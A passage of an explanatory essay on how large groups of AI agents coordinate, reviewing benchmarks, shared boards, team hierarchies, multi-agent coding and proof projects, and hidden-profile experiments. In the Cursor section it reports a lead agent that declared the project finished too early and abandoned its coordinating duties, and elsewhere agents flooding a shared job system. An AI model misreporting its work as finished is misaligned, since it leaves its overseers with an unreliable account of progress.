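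They then used ordinary text passages as stand-ins for cards. With 5,000 passages, the full list came to about 448,000 tokens and all 200 attempts failed, presumably because the list was too long for the model. When given a shortlist of up to 20 passages instead, the model chose correctly 88.5% of the time, down from 98% with 100 passages. Newer models can read longer lists, but they would still have to process every card on every search.

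These tests assume that descriptions are accurate. For *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) instead collected nearly 10,000 real agents from public marketplaces and ran the most promising candidates to see which could do each task. Of the top five agents suggested by the best search method, 38% were suitable when the request was concrete and 23% when it was a general goal. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the researchers tried only 20 agents on each task.

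Agents with similar descriptions often performed differently, so Wu and colleagues tried giving candidates small test tasks before ranking them. In their main comparison, the score for the top five rose by less than 2% for three ranking methods and fell by nearly 3% for the fourth, though they describe the improvement as substantial.

### Finding the right informant

An agent looking for information may have to ask several others and combine their answers. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces a test of this called PeopleJoin. It simulates organisations of 2 to 20 people, each with different documents. An agent works for one of these people and has to answer a question, such as which departments have the largest budgets. It can search a directory with brief and sometimes misleading hints about what people know, and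 message anyone privately.

The main test had 500 questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the three models tested, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

| Approach | Score out of 100 | Messages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to ask | 54.8 | 9.0 |
| Send everyone the original question once | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| Ask nobody else | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Ideal agent | 100 | 7.0 |

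Asking everyone gave worse answers than choosing whom to ask. One likely reason is that the original question often required facts from several people, so someone who knew only one fact could not answer it.

For 22% of the questions, the directory wrongly listed someone who did not have the information but knew who did. The agent then had to follow that person's directions, and its average score on these questions fell to 38. It scored 87.5 on recognising questions that nobody in the organisation could answer.

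Jhamtani and colleagues examined 40 imperfect answers. In half of them, the agent had not contacted everyone it needed to. In another quarter, it had asked a badly worded or overly specific question, so the other person wrongly concluded that they had nothing relevant. Even with a directory of whom to contact, an agent still has to know what to ask.

The simulated people were probably not the main reason for the low scores. When a human played one of them in 100 questions, the agent scored 50, compared with 44 in the full simulation. But the models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The main results also combine organisations of all sizes, so they do not show whether finding informants gets harder as an organisation grows.

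A later version of the test let agents build their own knowledge of an organisation. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, asked GPT-4o agents 248 questions across five organisations and let them keep notes between questions. Answering a question took about eight messages on average, and two ways of keeping notes each saved about 1.6 messages per question. A third gave the most accurate answers, but none was best in every organisation.

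### Records of the work itself

A directory points to an agent that has the information, while a shared record contains the information itself. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared record, despite its title. Agents save step-by-step records of their tasks, and other agents search these for similar tasks. This improved results and reduced the number of steps in simulated household and website tasks, although the agents did not coordinate with each other.

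The idea of a shared record is much older than language models. In a blackboard system, specialist programs monitor a shared store and add to a partial solution whenever they can. Human teams use task boards to show who has taken which job, and code repositories to hold a program's current version and history. The clinic agents in Paliskara and colleagues' test also had shared notes.

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an ant that leaves a scent trail on its way back from food. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) lists four parts of stigmergy, drawn from Francis Heylighen's work: an agent that acts, a medium that keeps traces, the trace itself, and a rule that links traces to later actions. In a software project, the medium could be the code repository,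 the trace a proposed change, and the rule "review any change that is waiting".

*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes AI agents that work this way. Some look for problems and post them on a board, others post fixes, and others review the fixes before adding them to the program. The agents run on a schedule, and the board is their only memory between runs. A new agent can therefore continue another agent's work without knowing anything about that agent.

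This works only if agents write things down and look at what others have written. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues tested this with groups of four agents in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026). Two of the agents each had half of a calculation, such as one of two numbers to multiply, and needed the other half to finish. Each agent could use a shared memory store that seemed to be its own private workspace, and nobody told it that other agents existed.

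When the agents really shared the store, both members of the pair got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the software and 47 of 50 in another. When each had a separate store, they never did. The result depended on one sentence in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents had looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and did not look again. Some other models never wrote down their half.

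The tasks were very simple, and the instructions named the missing number, so an agent could easily recognise its partner's entry. Even so, entries sometimes got mixed up. In one run, two agents working on unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name, and the second answer overwrote the first. The first agent noticed that the stored answer was wrong and submitted its own.

### A board of reserved bays

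In the depot, a shared board could list every charging bay and when any reservation on it ends. Each time robot A charged, it would exchange five messages with the board: a request for the free bays, the list, a reservation, a confirmation and a release when it finished. Without the board, A might message every other robot when it takes a bay and again when it leaves. The table assumes that each robot charges twice per shift.

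| | 5 robots | 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per charge without the board | 8 | 998 |
| Messages per charge with the board | 5 | 5 |
| Messages per shift without the board | 80 | 998,000 |
| Messages per shift with the board | 50 | 5,000 |

The board saves few messages in the small depot but nearly all of them in the large one. A doesn't need to know which robots are charging or even how many robots there are.

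Two robots might still see that bay 7 is free and try to reserve it at the same moment. The board can prevent a double booking by handling one reservation at a time and refusing any for a bay already taken. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes such clashes and duplicated work as solved engineering problems. It describes endless reactions as harder to prevent. One agent responds to another's note, the other responds to that, and both keep using tokens without making progress. A time limit, or a rule to stop when nothing new has appeared for a while, can end such a loop.

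### What the board leaves out

The board shows reservations but not intentions. At 11:55 it might list 60 free bays while 100 robots are planning to charge at noon. It also does not show how urgently a robot needs its bay. In the depot of 5, A let B go first because it could see that B's battery was nearly empty. With the board, A might be at 60% charge and keep the last bay while B runs out of power nearby. The depot could add battery levels and planned charging times, but the robots would then have to update the board much more often. A code repository similarly shows what an agent has written but not what the agent plans to write next.

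The board also becomes inaccurate when changes go unrecorded. Suppose 2% of the robots that reserve a bay break down on the way. With 1,000 reservations per shift, 20 of the 200 bays would be empty but unavailable by the end of the shift. If unused reservations expired after ten minutes, fewer than one bay would be blocked this way at a time, on average, but a working robot stuck behind a fallen box for 11 minutes would also lose its reservation.

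A robot can sometimes fill these gaps by asking. If the board shows which robot reserved each bay, it also serves as a directory, and B can ask those robots one at a time until it finds one that can wait.

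## Dividing a large group into small ones

Asking other robots one at a time is practical when there are only a few. A large depot can keep the number small by dividing its robots into teams, so each robot deals mostly with its teammates. A gatekeeper in each team can handle contact with the rest of the depot, as Johnson and colleagues proposed.

### The number of links

A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs. If it splits into ten teams of ten, each team contains 45 pairs, or 450 in total. If each team has a gatekeeper and the ten gatekeepers all know one another, they add 45 pairs, for a total of 495. One-to-one understanding remains inside the teams and between the gatekeepers. The other 90 agents each know their nine teammates and can treat each other team as a unit, such as "the aisle 12 team, which hands over about 40 parcels an hour".

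In a larger group, the gatekeepers can form groups of ten as well, with gatekeepers of their own.

| Agents | Pairs in an undivided group | Pairs that have to know each other in groups of ten | Most links a message has to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 49,995 | 7 |

With groups of ten, n agents need 5(n − 1) links, so the number of links grows only in proportion to n. But messages between teams take longer routes. In the group of 100, such a message goes from the sender to its gatekeeper, then to the other team's gatekeeper, and then to the recipient.

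Whether the gatekeepers can keep up depends on how much the teams need to communicate with one another. Suppose each of the 100 agents sends one message a minute. If the agents choose recipients at random, about 91 of the 100 messages leave the sender's team, and each gatekeeper has to pass on about 18 a minute. If 95% of messages stay within the team, each gatekeeper passes on only one a minute.

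### Where to draw the boundaries

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. One example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures within a room soon even out, while differences between rooms last much longer. We can therefore predict a room's temperature over the next few minutes without considering the other rooms. Over several days, we need the other rooms' average temperatures but not the temperature of each cubicle.

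The same should be true of a well-divided depot. Suppose each of robot A's nine teammates delays it by an average of 30 seconds per shift, and each of the other 490 robots delays it by an average of a tenth of a second. The teammates cause 270 seconds of delay in total, and the other robots cause 49. A can plan around each teammate individually and allow 49 seconds for all the other robots together.

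In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a related rule for dividing a program. Each part should hide one design decision that might change, and the other parts should rely only on its interface, meaning what it does and how to request it. Parnas compared two ways of dividing a program that makes an alphabetical index. In one, each part performed one step of the processing, and every part depended on how the program stored its text, so changing the storage format meant changing them all. In the other, a single part stored the text and supplied it on request, so only that part had to change.

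In the depot, the aisle 12 team's interface could specify where the team hands over parcels and how many it can handle per hour. Other teams would not need to know which robot serves which shelf, and the aisle 12 team could change those assignments without telling them.

A division can fail if the interfaces leave out a dependency. Suppose the teams in aisles 12 and 13 have separate charging bays, and each lets up to eight of its robots charge at once. Neither team knows that all the bays share one electrical circuit, which can supply only 12 robots. Each team keeps to its own limit, but together they can overload the circuit and cut the power to both aisles. The depot could add electricity use to each team's interface, but only after somebody noticed the problem. The rounding rule in Destefanis and Aste's eight-step programs was a dependency of this kind.

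### Subteams that overlap and change

The best way to divide the group may change during the work. If a fallen rack blocks aisles 12 and 13, robots from both teams need to clear it together and then go back to their own jobs. *Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams* (Scerri, Xu and colleagues, 2004) describes a model of teamwork for this kind of situation, in which hundreds of members work in subteams that change over time. Software proxies handle the coordination for the members.

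The proxies shared information through a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few connect distant members and so shorten routes. If 500 robots stood in a ring and each could contact only the two nearest robots on each side, a message would need 125 steps to reach the far side. Adding a few dozen links between randomly chosen robots would cut most routes to a small fraction of that. A robot could then pass a report to whichever contact seemed most likely to need it, or to be able to identify a robot that did, instead of sending it to every robot.

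This approach no longer guarantees that the whole team shares one set of mutual beliefs about the plan, which the older theories of joint intentions and SharedPlans require. If only a subteam's members agree on the details of their work, two subteams may start the same job or interfere with each other without realising it. Overlapping membership reduces this risk because a robot in both subteams can notice the conflict.

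Scerri and colleagues demonstrated teams at least ten times larger than any previously published, and the same proxies worked in two domains. Teams of hundreds could therefore function without every member following the whole plan. However, team size does not measure how much duplicated or conflicting work the members did.

### Teams of human teams

Psychologists use the term "multiteam system" for a set of teams that depend on one another and share a larger goal. In *Leadership in Multiteam Systems* (2006), DeChurch and Marks put 384 students into systems of three teams for a simulated air battle. They trained some of the leaders to plan strategy or to coordinate the teams. Both kinds of training improved coordination between the teams. Systems with better leadership also performed better, and better coordination between teams statistically accounted for this link.

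In an earlier simulation, Marks and colleagues (2005) found that coordination between teams predicted the whole system's performance, even after accounting for how well each team worked internally. This coordination mattered more when the teams' tasks depended more on one another. Dividing people into good small teams is therefore not enough if the teams have to combine their work. Both experiments used systems much smaller than the depot of 500, so they are evidence about links between teams but not about very large groups.

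### Hundreds of agents writing software

In 2026, AI companies described projects in which hundreds or thousands of agents worked together. These projects are the strongest evidence against the general claim that many agents cannot coordinate, but the companies were reporting on their own systems, and most of the reports lack a controlled comparison.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first attempt in which all the agents had equal status. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents kept the lock for too long or forgot to release it, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents write without a lock and rejected a change only if the file had changed since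 the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the whole browser.

Cursor's next designs gave agents different roles. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a version with one lead agent failed because the lead had too much to do. It had to plan, assign tasks, check on workers, review code and merge the results. It sometimes stopped running the other agents, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

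In the final design, a root planner can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker carries out its task on its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report, with the results and any concerns, to the planner that requested the task. The root planner has no information about which worker has which task, so it can direct hundreds of agents without one-to-one understanding of them.

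This system ran for a week without human help and made up to 1,000 changes to the code per hour. It avoided many dependencies by keeping workers apart and tolerated some of the conflicts that remained. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, one typo could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Allowing a small, steady number of errors worked better because other agents soon fixed them. The browser mostly ran but was far from a finished product, so the project is stronger evidence that hundreds of agents can make progress together than that they can produce good software.

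Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a later test that gives better evidence about managing dependencies. Cursor gave an old and a new version of its system the same task, models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests. The table compares the two versions when every agent ran on the model Grok 4.5.

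| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cursor stopped it before two hours | Passed 80% of the test after four hours |
| Changes in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Most conflicts in one file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components | 54, including three separate ones for SQL | 9 |

The three SQL components illustrate what Lin calls "split-brain" design, in which two planners unknowingly solve the same problem in different ways. Neither planner's workers could have prevented this, because they saw only their own tasks. In the new system, planners have to make sure no two parts of the project decide the same question. They also record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision has to refer to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent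 reconciles them and the correction spreads to the code that relies on them.

The new system also handles conflicts that do occur. When two workers change the same lines, a third agent with no stake in either version combines them. If an agent has to change code that others rely on, it leaves a comment with its reasons. The other agents' code then fails to compile, which leads them to the comment.

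These methods manage dependencies instead of just avoiding them. Their effect is hard to measure because Cursor changed many things at once, and much of the fall in conflicts came from the new system making fewer changes. The old system had about one conflict per change. If the new one kept up its initial pace, it had at most one for every two changes, a much smaller improvement than the totals suggest. Still, after four hours the new system had passed 73% to 85% of the test with four different combinations of models, while the old runs still going had passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system later passed the whole test.

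Lin suspects that the division helps mainly by reducing how much each agent has to hold in context. A planner never fills its context with the details of the code, and a worker never has to keep track of the whole project. This would help even a moderately sized team, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to coordinating many agents.

### A compiler without a leader

Task locks worked better in an Anthropic project with 16 agents and no leader. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to the shared code repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. Each lock covered only one task, whereas Cursor's agents had all been waiting for the same file.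 The smaller team and the different model may also have helped.

The 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. At first, there were hundreds of separate tests to work on, so each agent could fix a different failure. When they tried to compile Linux, there was only one visible problem to work on. Progress stopped because all the agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's changes, and adding more agents was useless.

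Carlini solved this by using GCC, an existing compiler, for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for the rest, which were chosen at random. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files chosen for the new compiler, so different agents could look for different bugs. A few dependencies between files remained. Some pairs worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another method to find them.

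The project succeeded largely because a person found a way to avoid the dependencies. The agents did less well when they could not avoid them. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke working parts of the compiler.

### Thousands of agents writing proofs

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to divide. An agent can use an intermediate theorem as soon as it knows the statement, without knowing how another agent proved it. The statement acts as an interface and the proof as its inner workings, as in Parnas's rule. A computer can also check each part if the proofs are written in the language Lean.

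Agents working on a large proof need to know which theorems to prove. In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they also duplicated work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others. Agents could use this record to find theorems that were ready to prove. Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files, so agents rarely had to edit the same file.

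A second attempt used 1,000 agents without Prove2Me. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens. A lead agent had to divide up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The database could process simultaneous updates from all 1,000 agents, so they did not have to wait for one another as Cursor's first agents had.

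Even if the lead had spent the entire project dealing with helpers, it would have had only 103 seconds for each, too little to know them all well. The database replaced most of the direct contact between the lead and the helpers. Anthropic had also partly divided the task by giving the agents 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Because the agents had this head start and a newer model, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from having more agents.

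The agents worked on separate theorems, but they were not fully independent when the programs that checked those theorems shared a machine. In earlier tests, Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine and had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic solved this by giving each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest case. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations describing fluid motion can break down, which settled a famous open problem. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and encouraged them to try different approaches. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others tried to prove the opposite. Agents could message only members of their own group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working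 at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

Dividing the agents into groups avoided most dependencies between approaches, since only one group had to succeed. OpenAI also used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. Codex acted partly as a gatekeeper, though it shared selected ideas instead of handling every message.

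The 10,000 agents in the successful group would form about 50 million pairs. All the agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. If each message went to one recipient, no more than about 5% of the pairs in that group can have exchanged even one. The group therefore solved a very hard problem without one-to-one contact between most of its members. This is strong evidence that a group this large can succeed. But OpenAI does not describe how the group divided its work or compare it with a smaller group on the same problem, so the result does not show which arrangement made this possible or whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

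### Whether people have to design the structure

The companies disagree about how much agents should write at the same time. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes the experience of Cognition, which also makes coding agents. Agents working in parallel make unstated choices about style and unusual cases, and these choices can conflict. Cognition found it useful to let several agents contribute ideas but keep the writing in a single sequence, which avoids many conflicts but is slower. Cursor's SQLite project suggests that parallel writing can also work if the system has ways to record and reconcile those choices.

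The business professor Ethan Mollick used to think that people would have to design organisations of agents carefully, as they do companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now argues that AI can learn to organise work too. The second Fermat project partly supports this, because its agents received little guidance beyond the roles of lead and helper, although they also had milestones, a database and automatic proof checking. Naming a chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game-building test, but adding a leader clearly helped the teams studied by Paliskara and colleagues share a budget. A leader may therefore matter most when someone has to choose between competing uses of a shared resource.

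### Bottlenecks, lost detail and failures

Every division creates points that a lot of work has to pass through. Cursor originally used one agent, the integrator, to check and combine all the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers, changes piled up. Lin reports that Cursor removed the integrator and let workers handle conflicts themselves. Cursor added subplanners for a similar reason, to spread the planning over more agents.

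Gatekeepers can also fail. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of breaking down during a shift. In the group of 100, there is a 10% chance that at least one of the ten gatekeepers breaks down and cuts off its team. If every team had two gatekeepers and all 20 knew one another, the chance that some team would lose both would fall to 0.1%, while the number of links would rise only from 495 to 630. Shared infrastructure needs similar protection. In the second Fermat project, all 1,000 agents reached the database, the shared code and the AI model through a single gateway, so a failure there could have stopped all of them.

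A less visible problem is that summaries lose detail. Suppose each agent writes a 1,000-word report, and each gatekeeper condenses ten reports into one of the same length. The first gatekeeper's report has an average of 100 words about each agent, and the next gatekeeper's has 10. After a third round, a report on 1,000 agents has an average of one word about each. It can still give the total number of parcels they delivered, but it could easily omit a warning about one damaged rack.

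A gatekeeper can reduce this loss by reporting exceptions in detail and everything else as totals. Cursor's workers report concerns and departures from the plan as well as finished work, and the planner can look at the current code directly. The worker or gatekeeper must still recognise which details matter to the other teams. The aisle 12 team would have no reason to report that eight of its robots were charging unless it knew that another team shared the circuit.

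## Where group-level understanding fails

If nobody tells a gatekeeper that another team needs a detail, the gatekeeper can leave it out. Group-level understanding always carries this risk because it consists largely of summaries. It fails mainly when one member matters individually, and when the members act so much alike that their differences no longer cancel out.

### Facts that only one member knows

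Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups handle information scattered among their members. In these tasks, the facts everybody knows favour the wrong option, while each member also knows a few facts that favour the right one.

Suppose three robots have to send a load through either the northern or the southern corridor. Seven facts favour north (N1 to N7) and four favour south (S1 to S4), and all are equally important. The table follows an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985).

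| | Facts for north | Facts for south | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | N1, N2, N3 | S1, S2, S3, S4 | South |
| Robot B | N1, N4, N5 | S1, S2, S3, S4 | South |
| Robot C | N1, N6, N7 | S1, S2, S3, S4 | South |
| All three together | N1 to N7 | S1 to S4 | North |

The robots would vote 3 to 0 for the wrong corridor. Counting their preferences does not reveal the problem, and adding robots with the same kind of partial knowledge would only make the majority look more convincing.

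Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose one of three candidates for student president. All three candidates had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When each student read only two of A's good points, 18% of 38 groups chose A, although the researchers had warned the students that others might have different information. In one version of the experiment, discussion raised support for the wrong candidate from 61% to 75%.

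Stasser and Titus explain this with two tendencies. People mostly mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. The second tendency gets stronger with group size. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact that everybody knows comes up 66% of the time in a group of three and 97% of the time in a group of ten. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time in both groups.

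*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review by Lu and colleagues of 65 studies on how groups share information and make decisions. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and cover more of the information everyone already had, but they did not necessarily bring up more of the facts that only one member knew or make better decisions.

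### The same test with AI agents

Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four AI agents, which had to choose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Each model played 400 episodes. The majority chose the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. More capable models did better in groups, but splitting the facts among agents lowered accuracy even for Mythos 5.

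*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) compared people and GPT-4.1 agents on the same three tasks.

| Correct choices | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 23% | 73% |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and a little under a third for GPT-4.1, an older model, so the problem affects both. Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups averaged 30% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 81%.

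Li and colleagues also report that the benefit of discussion shrank as groups grew, from 35 percentage points in groups of three to less than one point in groups of seven. This is weak evidence because each group size had different tasks, the groups of five, six and seven had only five tasks each, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups succeeded 4% of the time. When the researchers made each agent reveal everything it knew in its first message, success rose to 93%. The agents could combine the facts, so the groups had failed because their members didn't bring them up. A less demanding procedure, which didn't require any agent to know in advance who held the missing facts, raised success to 80%. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and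 voted.

These methods are practical in a group of four. If the 500 robots in the depot each spoke in turn for ten seconds, one round would take 83 minutes.

### Combining many pieces

With more data, agents can also struggle to combine the pieces. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split data among 2 to 100 agents and asked each agent for an answer that depended on all of it. The table shows the share of agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 that answered correctly.

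| What the task requires | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary from each agent, such as its largest number | 85% | 69% | 41% |
| Exchanges mainly between neighbours, such as for running totals | 62% | 28% | 14% |
| Details from every agent, such as for sorting a list | 36% | 10% | 0% |

Agents did best when each could reduce its data to a short summary. Finding the largest number overall depends on the one agent that holds it, but every agent knows to report its own largest number. In a hidden-profile task, an agent doesn't know what to report because it doesn't know which of its facts the others lack. Sorting is hard because no short summary can replace the individual numbers.

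Much of the decline came from the amount of data, which grew with the number of agents, rather than from coordination. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving all the data to a single agent using GPT-OSS-120B. On the summary tasks, its success rate fell from 97% with two agents' worth of data to 20% with 100 agents' worth. The success rate of teams using the same model fell from 82% to 10%. Relative to the single agent, splitting the data therefore reduced success by about 15% for two-agent teams and by half for 100-agent teams.

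The researchers also examined about 300 runs for specific mistakes. In 112 runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough others. In 90, they reached different answers, and in 86, they had all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these problems. One agent answered 208 after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. Newer models have since overtaken the three open-weight models tested, so current agents might make fewer of these mistakes.

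### Camps in the Flag Game

A larger group is more likely to include someone with decisive evidence, but also someone with misleading evidence. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) tested this with groups of 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents. Each agent saw a random piece covering one sixteenth of a hidden flag, and the group had to work out which of 28 countries the flag belonged to. The agents talked in random pairs, with one telling the other which country it thought was correct and why.

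Accuracy was highest with 16 agents. In one example with the French flag, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 agents split between France and Peru. Such splits became more common as groups grew, but didn't always happen. The table gives ranges because the percentages depend on how large a majority counts as agreement and how large a minority counts as a camp.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
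|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Suppose 20% of the pieces clearly suggest France and 5% clearly suggest Peru. A group of 16 has a 97% chance of including an agent with strong evidence for France, but only a 56% chance for Peru. In a group of 64, the chance for Peru rises to 96%. Agents with strong evidence for either country tend to keep their opinion, and each side keeps winning over agents whose own piece could belong to many flags. In the researchers' mathematical model, this process explains why camps form but does not, by itself, explain why average accuracy falls.

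In an interview with Engelland (2026), *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Pavlova draws a different comparison, saying that people in large groups mostly talk to those who already agree with them. That can't explain the result here, because the experiment paired agents at random. A split may be less dangerous than agreement on a wrong answer, because some agents still have the right one.

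Pavlova and Tanaka also measured how much good evidence helps groups of different sizes. Whatever the group's size, they gave one eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified the German flag. This raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in groups of 8 but only about 17 points in groups of 128.

It also mattered which agent received the evidence. In one game, six of the eight agents had uninformative pieces of evidence. Replacing one of these pieces raised accuracy by 13 to 75 points, depending on which agent held it. The most influential agent was the one whose messages could reach the others soonest. An aggregate such as "one agent in eight has good evidence" would leave out this difference.

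### Whether copies already understand each other

One objection is that AI agents may not need to learn about each other individually. If 500 robots run the same software, each can predict any other by working out what it would do in the other's place. Copies would then have a kind of one-to-one understanding that takes no effort to maintain, however large the group.

This is partly right, but copies share only some of what 1:1 understanding covers.

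| What A wants to know about B | Whether A can infer it from itself |
|---|---|
| How B reacts to a given situation | Mostly, if both have the same software and instructions |
| What B can do | Only if B's hardware is the same and works properly |
| What B's current job is | No |
| Where B is and what it is doing | No |
| What B has seen that A has not | No |

A knows how B would respond to a given situation, but not which situation B is in. If A knows that it would charge at 15%, it can predict that B would do the same, but it still has to find out B's battery level. A cannot learn B's activity or charge by examining itself, and these are the two kinds of robot information that go out of date fastest.

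Copies of a model do not always use their self-knowledge to understand each other. In one test, Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible orders. Each copy assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, although they were doing what it would have done with their orders.

Copies can also share blind spots. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models judge a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Three copies of one model were all wrong about the same teammate far more often than three independent observers would be, partly because some teammates were hard for any model to judge. After allowing for this, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were still wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected, though two smaller models showed no such excess. If three observers are each wrong 20% of the time, they are all wrong 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent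 and 20% of the time when their errors always coincide. Asking more copies about B may therefore add little.

Two systems, A and B, may fail to coordinate even if they predict each other perfectly. Identical reasoning helps them if they have to meet at the same dock, but if they have to use different charging bays, it sends both to the same one. A can foresee this and switch to the other bay, but B will foresee it and switch too. Two exact copies in the same situation can choose differently only if something, such as a random number, makes them different.

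### How correlation undoes the advantage of size

A large group of independent agents is easy to predict as a whole because their individual choices largely cancel out. This works much less well if their choices are correlated. Suppose N robots each go north with probability p, and r is the correlation between the choices of any two robots. The variance of the number that go north is

N p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

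The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. With r = 0, the formula reduces to the one for independent choices. The term (N − 1)r appears because each robot's choice is linked to those of the N − 1 others, so the same correlation has a much larger effect in a large group. The table uses p = ½.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation, 5 robots | Standard deviation, 500 robots | Independent robots that would vary as much, as a share of the group, as these 500 |
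|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 11 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 27 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 250 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes little difference in the small depot but raises the typical deviation in the large one from about 11 robots to about 80. If the northern area had room for 300 robots, it would overflow roughly one time in four instead of about 3 times in a million. Adding robots would hardly help, because at this correlation the share going north varies as much as it would with about 10 independent robots, even if the depot has thousands.

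Similar agents can also cause trouble when their choices are uncorrelated but share a bias. If each of the 500 robots independently goes north with probability 0.7, about 350 go north every time and the area almost always overflows. The formula does not capture this because it describes the spread around the average, and a shared bias shifts the average itself.

### Agents that make the same choice

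Anthropic observed several cases of AI agents behaving alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light), although they could have messaged each other to choose different projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

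The consequences were worse when agents shared a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

The branch names are good evidence of similarity, because independent programmers would be unlikely to choose the same name so often. The job queue is less clear evidence, because an agent could gain by asking more often than the others, so very different agents might also have flooded the system. Anthropic does not report a comparison with a mixed group. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

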